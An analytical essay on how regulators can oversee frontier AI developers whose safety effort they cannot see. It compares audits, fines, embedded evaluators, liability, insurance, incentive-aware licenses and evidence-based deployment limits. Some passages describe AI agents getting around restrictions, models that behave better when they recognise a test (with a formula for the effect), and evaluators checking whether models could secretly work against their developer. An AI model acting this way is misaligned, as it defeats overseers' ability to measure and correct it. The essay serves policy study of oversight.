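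A regulator could look for AI's equivalent of rework and unfinished jobs in aircraft factories, such as how often agents get around their restrictions and how quickly staff respond to alerts. But nobody knows how well these predict a catastrophe. Aircraft makers learned which factory problems matter from decades of investigated accidents, but AI has had few serious incidents to learn from.

A badly built plane endangers few people until it flies, so a limit on finished planes comes early enough. A limit on finished AI models can come too late because a model can cause harm before it is finished, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

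AI is easier to fix after deployment than aircraft. If Boeing discovers a fault in its assembly, workers may have to inspect hundreds of planes by hand. Cruise could correct its software in 950 cars at once, and an AI developer can likewise update a model on its servers for every customer. But this helps only if the developer notices a fault quickly and reports it. Cruise could fix its cars within weeks, but its regulator stopped trusting it to report what was wrong with them.

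## What can a regulator do when it cannot see safety effort?

California's regulators stopped trusting Cruise, a self-driving car company, after learning that its account of its own accident was unreliable. A regulator that can't see an AI developer's safety effort has five main alternatives to trusting the developer. It can look for better signals of effort, make developers pay for harm, offer terms that only safe developers would accept, license private companies to do the inspecting, or adjust the deployment limit as evidence comes in. All five still require someone to notice a lapse, an accident or a failed test, so none removes the problem completely.

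### How far fines can replace audits

An audit doesn't have to catch every lapse to make a developer careful. Suppose skipping care saves a developer *c*, auditors catch the lapse with probability π, and the fine is *F*. The developer takes care if

π × *F* ≥ *c*

A regulator can therefore audit half as often if it doubles the fine. If care costs $10 million, a 10% chance of getting caught requires a fine of $100 million, and a 1% chance requires $1 billion. Audits are expensive and higher fines cost the government almost nothing, so rare audits with huge fines look cheaper than frequent audits with smaller fines.

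Raising the fine adds no deterrence once it exceeds what the company can lose. A company with *W* to lose ignores any part of a fine above *W*, so the chance of detection has to be at least *c*/*W*, where *c* is what the company saves by skipping safety effort. If *c* is $10 million and *W* is $500 million, the chance of detection has to be at least 2%, however large the fine.

The law often caps fines below what a developer could pay without going bankrupt. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a fine wouldn't persuade a developer to spend $10 million to avoid one violation, even if it were sure to be caught. The EU can fine a developer with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million, which would deter a lapse that saved €10 million if auditors caught about 1.7% of such lapses.

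Auditing mistakes weaken fines just as they weaken the threat of losing a license. If auditors catch 10% of careless developers but also wrongly fault 5% of careful ones, the fine must be $200 million instead of $100 million.

### Audits hidden in real use

Audits catch little if models behave better when they recognize a test. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes drawing the audit from real use:

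1. Before the audit period, the auditor picks at random which requests to check. The auditor publishes a coded version of the list, which nobody can read yet and the auditor can't change later.
2. The model handles every request as usual.
3. The auditor judges the chosen requests afterward and reveals the list, so others can confirm that nobody swapped the samples.

The model can't tell which requests are on the list, so it can't save its best behavior for them. In an ordinary audit, the measured failure rate is

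*p* × (1 − *d* × ε)

where *p* is the true rate, *d* is the chance that the model recognizes a test, and ε is the share of failures it avoids when it does. A model that fails 4% of the time in real use, recognizes 80% of tests and then avoids 90% of its failures would score 1.1%. It would pass a test with a 2% limit. The hidden audit would give 4% on average.

deVadoss supports this with proofs and simulations on synthetic data, not tests of real language models. Someone independent of the developer also has to judge the results, which may mean reading customers' conversations. And a random sample mostly finds common failures. If one conversation in a million leads to serious harm, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including one.

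If auditors can't sample real use, they may have to build a test from the developer's description of that use, which the developer can misstate. Suppose a tool fails on 1% of billing questions and 9% of medical ones. It gets equal numbers of each, so its true failure rate is 5%. If the developer declares that 80% are billing questions, the test will show a rate of 2.6%. deVadoss suggests a penalty based on the square of the gap between declared and actual use. This discourages large misstatements, but one half as large brings roughly half the benefit for a quarter of the penalty, so the developer still gains from a small one.

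### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and sees things that outsiders can't. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to host such evaluators, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

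Under the accord, each company monitors its models and has an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the monitoring and the internal checks, and an independent board committee receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Companies can therefore choose their own examiners and negotiate what the examiners see.

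Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest so far to what the two companies promised. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by mid-October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly. The METR employees can't see customer data, which would rule out an audit based on real conversations. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

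Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, because an evaluator with a large contract to protect has much the same conflict of interest as the developer's own staff.

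OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether safeguards would detect this.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
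- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

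The four projects examine models, training and safeguards, but thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This may be the biggest gap for a regulator interested in safety effort.

Some evidence suggests that expert outsiders find real weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. For example, Anthropic relied on a survey about model use that METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how the questions were framed.

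But evaluators are few and short of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) Even with unlimited time, evaluators couldn't be sure a model would behave in new situations as it did in tests, a problem researchers described to NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

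A regulator could make evaluators more independent by choosing them itself and paying them from a fee charged to all developers. It could also give them a legal right to access, so that a developer couldn't end an awkward investigation by letting a contract expire.

### Employees who report lapses

Employees may know about lapses that no auditor would find. If 30 people know that colleagues rushed a test, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 45%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 14%. Protecting whistleblowers therefore makes detection more likely, as more audits would, and probably costs less.

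That fear is evident at OpenAI. In October, it fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who can't tell what they are allowed to discuss with evaluators will probably talk to them less.

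Whistleblowers can report only what they notice, so a regulator also needs incident reports from the company's monitoring systems. The value of these reports depends on how the law defines an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues for reading the Act's reporting duty broadly, in light of its purpose. A narrow reading could exclude close calls, which are especially useful when catastrophes are rare.

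### Making developers pay for harm

If developers paid for all the harm they caused, a regulator wouldn't need to see their safety effort, because they would gain as much from preventing an accident as everyone else does. In the earlier example, a $10 million check cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. A developer that had to repeat this check every year would do so if it had to pay for the whole accident.

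A developer with $500 million can pay only 5% of the damage, so it skips the check. The check would be worthwhile only if the developer had at least $1 billion to lose. A trillion-dollar company could pay for most accidents, but it would still ignore most of the cost of a $20 trillion catastrophe. Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Under a negligence rule, the victim has to prove that the developer was careless, which brings back the problem of verifying effort. Strict liability avoids this problem because the victim only has to prove that the developer's AI caused the harm, though that can still be difficult if several companies' models were involved.

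Lawsuits can also uncover evidence because courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, but the case could reveal far more about how OpenAI works than its published reports do.

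A regulator could require a bond, which is money that a company deposits in advance and loses if its AI causes harm. The company then can't spend or move the money before victims can claim it. If the company with $500 million raised enough from investors to post a $1 billion bond, it would have just enough at stake to make the check worth running. But if the money would have earned five percentage points more in the business than on deposit, the bond costs the company $50 million a year, five times as much as the check.

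### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can cover more harm than a company could pay for on its own. Suppose the law requires every developer to buy $10 billion in coverage, and the check reduces the annual chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. An insurer that can tell whether a developer runs the check can charge $100 million if it does and $200 million if it doesn't. Running the check then costs the developer $10 million and saves it $100 million in premiums.

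If the insurer can't tell which developers ran the check, it has to charge them all the same premium, so running the check saves a developer nothing. Insurance then makes things worse, because the developer no longer risks even its own $500 million.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this moral hazard. Besides setting prices, insurers can leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect the customer, refuse coverage, fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules. But they have sometimes undermined prevention by underpricing risks to win customers, or by encouraging companies to treat safety as a checklist and hide information.

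Trout breaks the question into two parts. The first is how far companies fall short of the right level of care without insurance, because this determines how much an insurer could improve their care. Companies fall short when they can't pay for the harm they might cause, expect a government bailout, are racing competitors or are overconfident. An insurer could do more to prevent catastrophes that hurt other people, which are the main danger from frontier AI, than defects that hurt a company's own customers, who can punish it by leaving.

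Trout thinks insurers won't achieve this potential by default, and recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes. Ideally, the major developers would all buy coverage from a mutual, a specialized insurer that they owned together. As the only insurer, it would have no competitors to undercut it. The requirement would also bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself.

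A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would give them a reason to monitor one another. If five members shared losses equally, a $10 billion accident at one would cost each of them $2 billion. However, the members might agree to monitor one another leniently, and because they compete, they would resist inspections that could reveal their secrets. The insurer could also go bankrupt, since it would have few members and might face losses larger than its funds.

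Trout argues from economic theory and the record of insurers in other industries, which doesn't show how well anyone could price AI catastrophes. Trout also works for a company that insures AI, although it didn't fund the research.

### A license that careless developers wouldn't buy

A regulator could instead design a license that careless developers choose not to buy. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works like a bet. A developer pays a fee to enter the market, and how much it can then earn depends on how its model performs in the regulator's tests.

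Suppose a model complies with the rules if it passes a test more than 90% of the time. The regulator charges a fee of 90 to enter, and the developer earns 100 if its model passes and nothing if it fails. A developer whose model passes 95% of the time expects to earn 95, so it pays the fee. One whose model passes 60% of the time expects to earn only 60, so it stays out. The regulator doesn't need to know either model's pass rate, because the developers use their own knowledge when they decide whether to enter.

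This works perfectly only if no non-compliant developer can expect to earn more than the fee from any license on offer, and every compliant developer can expect to earn more than the fee from at least one. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can meet both conditions exactly when the set of non-compliant test results is a credal set, meaning that it is closed and convex. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, as it does here because a model that passes exactly 90% of the time doesn't comply. Convex means that randomly switching between two non-compliant models can't produce a compliant result.

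Checklists often fail this condition. Suppose a checklist allows a model to leak private data in at most 10% of tests and give dangerous advice in at most 10%. One model leaks data 15% of the time but never gives dangerous advice, and another does the reverse, so neither complies. But a developer that answers each request with one of the two models, chosen at random with equal probability, leaks data 7.5% of the time and gives dangerous advice 7.5% of the time. It meets both limits without improving either model.

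Changing the fee can't fix this. Any fee that keeps out both bad models also keeps out an honest developer whose only model makes each mistake 7.5% of the time. The mixture's expected earnings are the average of what the two bad models would earn, so if neither can earn back the fee, the mixture can't either. The honest developer's test results look the same as the mixture's, so its expected earnings also fall short of the fee.

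A limit on the combined error rate would solve the mathematical problem, although some developers that met the old checklist would no longer comply. Whether the mixture really evades the rule depends on the kind of harm. Customers are no worse off than with the honest developer's model if only the average number of mistakes matters, but they are worse off if an attacker can keep trying until the weaker model answers.

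When harm is rare, even small errors by the regulator can also drive careful developers out of the license scheme. Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe if the developer is careful and a 1% chance if it is careless. With a fee of 995 and earnings of 1,000 if nothing goes wrong, the careful developer expects to earn 999 and enters, while the careless one expects to earn 990 and stays out. But the careful developer risks 995 for an expected profit of 4. If the regulator wrongly blamed it for a catastrophe 0.5% of the time, its expected earnings would fall to about 994, less than the fee, and it would stay out too.

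Singh and colleagues tested their approach on fairness rules and on models that rely on misleading patterns in data, where evidence is plentiful. They assume that the evidence reflects how a model behaves, which may not hold if the model detects that it is being tested. Because developers pay the fee before any harm occurs, it avoids one weakness of liability, but it keeps out developers that cannot raise the money.

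### Letting companies choose their rules

The economist Roland Fryer argues in *The Economics of Regulating AI* (*Wall Street Journal*, March 2026) that regulators often can't observe a company's costs, motives or daily behavior, and that companies take advantage of this. He says he works with companies that dropped hiring algorithms because the legal risk wasn't worth it, even though the algorithms chose on merit better than people did.

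Fryer's solution, as aritang summarizes it, is a menu of rules. For example, a developer could choose light rules and open itself fully to a certified auditor (track A), or keep its secrets and pay for all the harm it causes (track B). The regulator sets the terms so that safe and risky developers prefer different tracks. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which an audit costs 20 and has a 50% chance of catching a risky developer, which then pays a penalty of 200:

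| | Safe developer | Risky developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of track A | 20 | 20 + 0.5 × 200 = 120 |
| Cost of track B, equal to expected harm | 30 | 100 |
| Choice | A | B |

The regulator learns something from each developer's choice that it wouldn't learn from a uniform rule. But risky developers choose track A too if the auditor catches fewer than 40% of them. A developer with almost no assets would choose track B whether it was safe or risky, because it couldn't pay for the harm and would go bankrupt. Track B would therefore need a bond or compulsory insurance.

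aritang raises two further difficulties. A developer isn't simply safe or risky, since it also decides how careful to be after choosing a track. And some companies don't know how risky they are. That is a serious objection for frontier AI, where developers' own models have surprised them.

### Private regulators

Governments have trouble hiring enough people who understand frontier AI. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that governments license several private regulators and require each developer to choose one. The government would set the goal, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a bioweapon than existing tools do. The private regulators would set the detailed requirements and compete to find the best way to test whether models meet the goal.

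Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that this addresses two problems at once. Governments can't translate their goals into technical rules quickly enough, but if they leave the job to industry, private companies end up making decisions that belong to the public. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a private regulator would lose its whole market if the government found it had missed its goals. This threat is more believable than a threat to shut down a developer that hospitals depend on, because a private regulator's customers could move to another regulator.

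The government still has to find out whether a private regulator has met its goals. If the regulator oversaw driverless cars, the government could count crashes. For bioweapon risk, it can't wait for an attack, so it would have to judge the regulator's tests, which takes much of the expertise the government originally lacked.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary private oversight. Developers that met a private body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would oversee whole companies instead of individual models, so their standards could also cover internal deployment.

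A developer would join if the protection was worth more than the cost of meeting the standards, for example if it expected misuse lawsuits to cost $50 million a year and certification cost $30 million. A developer close to bankruptcy might expect to pay only $5 million before it ran out of money, so it would stay out, even if its models were more dangerous. For developers that joined, the private body's standards would replace part of the pressure from lawsuits. If those standards were weak, the developers might take less care than before. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the lowest standards, but they too depend on the government noticing that a private body has become lax.

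### How to pay a private regulator

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how paying private regulators for each unsafe company they catch can backfire. In its model, a regulator can invest in good inspections or do almost nothing, and companies see which it has chosen before they decide how safe to be. Without government payments, the regulator loses 1 per company if it invests in good inspections and breaks even if it does almost nothing.

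Suppose the government pays the regulator a bounty of 3 for each unsafe company it catches. If good inspections scare every company into being safe, the regulator collects no bounties and loses 1 per company. It does better by cutting its inspections, but companies notice and become careless again.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator by default and withholding payment if the government finds that it missed unsafe behavior it should have caught. With a payment of 3, a regulator whose inspections keep companies safe earns 3 − 1 = 2 per company. A regulator that does nothing while its companies are unsafe earns nothing if the government discovers every miss.

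If the government discovers a miss only with probability *m*, the lazy regulator expects 3 × (1 − *m*). The regulator then does better by inspecting well only if *m* is above one third. Bova and colleagues likewise conclude that the government would have to keep watching the market closely. Good inspections also have to catch enough unsafe companies to deter them. In the simulations, generous payments could slow down companies whose technology wasn't very risky.

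### A limit that rises with evidence

A regulator can also raise the deployment limit as a reward. Boeing earned increases in its production limit by showing that its factories had improved, and an AI developer could earn the right to deploy more in the same way.

The model of a capped developer shows how this adds to the private return to safety. In Example C, the developer gains nothing from safety, and each deployment competes with safety work for staff. A fixed cap of 6 deployments leads to no safety effort and expected harm of 30. Now suppose the regulator may raise the cap to 8 for good, depending on the evidence:

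1. The increase would raise the developer's profit from 42 to 48 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, starting next period, that is worth 6 × 0.9/0.1 = 54 (ignoring the cost of later safety work).
2. If each unit of safety effort raises the chance of the increase by 10 percentage points, the private return to a unit of effort is 5.4.
3. With 6 deployments, each unit of effort also costs the developer 3 in lost staff time, so it chooses an effort of 5.4 − 3 = 2.4.
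4. Expected harm falls from 30 to 6 × (5 − 2.4) = 15.6.

Once the developer has its increase, however, it has no reason to keep up the effort. With 8 deployments and no safety effort, harm would be 40, more than under the fixed cap. The regulator therefore has to be able to lower the limit again. If each unit of effort reduces the chance that the limit returns to 6 deployments by 10 percentage points, the developer chooses an effort of 1.4, and harm is 28.8, slightly less than under the fixed cap even with a third more deployments.

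The incentive is weaker when effort has less effect on the evidence. If each unit of effort raised the chance of an increase by only 5 percentage points, the private return would be 2.7, less than the 3 it costs in staff time, so the developer would make no effort. A developer that can improve its test scores more cheaply than its safety will put its effort into the scores.

Developers will repeatedly ask for higher deployment limits, which gives an unsafe model more chances to pass by luck. If it has a 5% chance each time, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. deVadoss examines a rule that halves the permitted chance of error with each attempt, so that the total stays below 5%. But safe models also become less likely to pass. If a test allows no failures, showing that a model fails less than 1% of the time would take about 370 trials on the first attempt and 990 on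 the tenth. A model that fails once in a thousand trials would pass 69% of the time on the first attempt and only 37% on the tenth. A less strict rule restores part of the permitted chance of error each time a developer passes, but it limits only the share of approvals that are wrong.

A deployment limit should usually fall faster than it rises, because an accident is stronger evidence than a clean record. In the earlier example, a careless company was ten times as likely as a careful one to cause a catastrophe. Starting from even odds that the company was careless, 20 clean releases barely changed the estimate, but a single accident would raise it to 91%.

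Hadfield describes a way to tighten a limit quickly. Developers would have to register their models, and business customers would have to check the registration, perhaps each time they used a model. The government could then stop most commercial use of a model by suspending its registration.

### When honesty lowers the limit

A limit that falls after every incident gives developers a reason to hide incidents. In the example, losing two deployments costs the developer 54. If it hides an incident and is discovered, the most it can lose is the whole business, worth 48 × 0.9/0.1 = 432. It will report the incident only if the chance of discovery is at least 54/432 = 12.5%.

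If that chance is only 5%, the developer does better by concealing an incident whenever an honest report would make it lose more than 0.05 × 432 = 21.6. The regulator could reduce the limit by less after an honest report, but this gives the developer less reason to prevent incidents. A heavier penalty can make up for poor detection, but, as with fines, only until the developer has nothing left to lose.

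A developer can also monitor its models less, so that it has fewer incidents to report and can truthfully say it knows of none. A regulator should therefore require monitoring, since an auditor can check that the monitoring system ran and what staff did about its alerts. The regulator should also avoid treating a rise in reports as proof of a rise in danger, because better monitoring can also increase reports.

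A falling incident count can mislead in the other direction. deVadoss points out that a regulator judging by a count of AI failures will always favor withdrawing the AI if people fail less often, whatever their work costs. Suppose an AI system fails on 3% of tasks and people fail on 1%. Replacing the system with people prevents two failures per hundred tasks. If paying people to do those tasks costs more than the two failures would have, the public loses even though the regulator's incident count falls.

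The responses suit different conditions:

| Response | Frequent or rare harm | Solvent or insolvent firm | Good or poor tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and fines | Better for frequent harm, since samples miss rare failures | A firm with little to lose needs more frequent audits | Poor tests require audits drawn from real use |
| Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers | Useful for both, since they can find lapses before any harm occurs | Access and protection matter more than the firm's wealth | Most useful when tests are poor |
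| Liability | Works for both, up to what the firm can pay | Solvent firms only | Doesn't need tests, but victims must prove the cause |
| Bonds and insurance | Insurers can price frequent harm more easily, but add most for catastrophes | Most useful for firms that couldn't pay victims themselves | Insurers need good tests or inspections to reward care |
| License that pays out on test results | Frequent harm, since small errors ruin it when harm is rare | Firms that can raise the fee | Good tests only |
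| Menu of rules | Either, if auditors can find the danger in advance | Solvent firms, unless the law requires bonds or insurance | Needs auditors who catch enough risky firms |
| Private regulators | Frequent harm, which lets the government check their work | Compulsory oversight can cover any firm, while liability protection attracts only solvent ones | Could improve poor tests, if the government can recognize better ones |
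| Limit that responds to evidence | Frequent harm or informative close calls | Any firm that expects to profit from growth | Good tests, plus a real chance of exposing hidden incidents |
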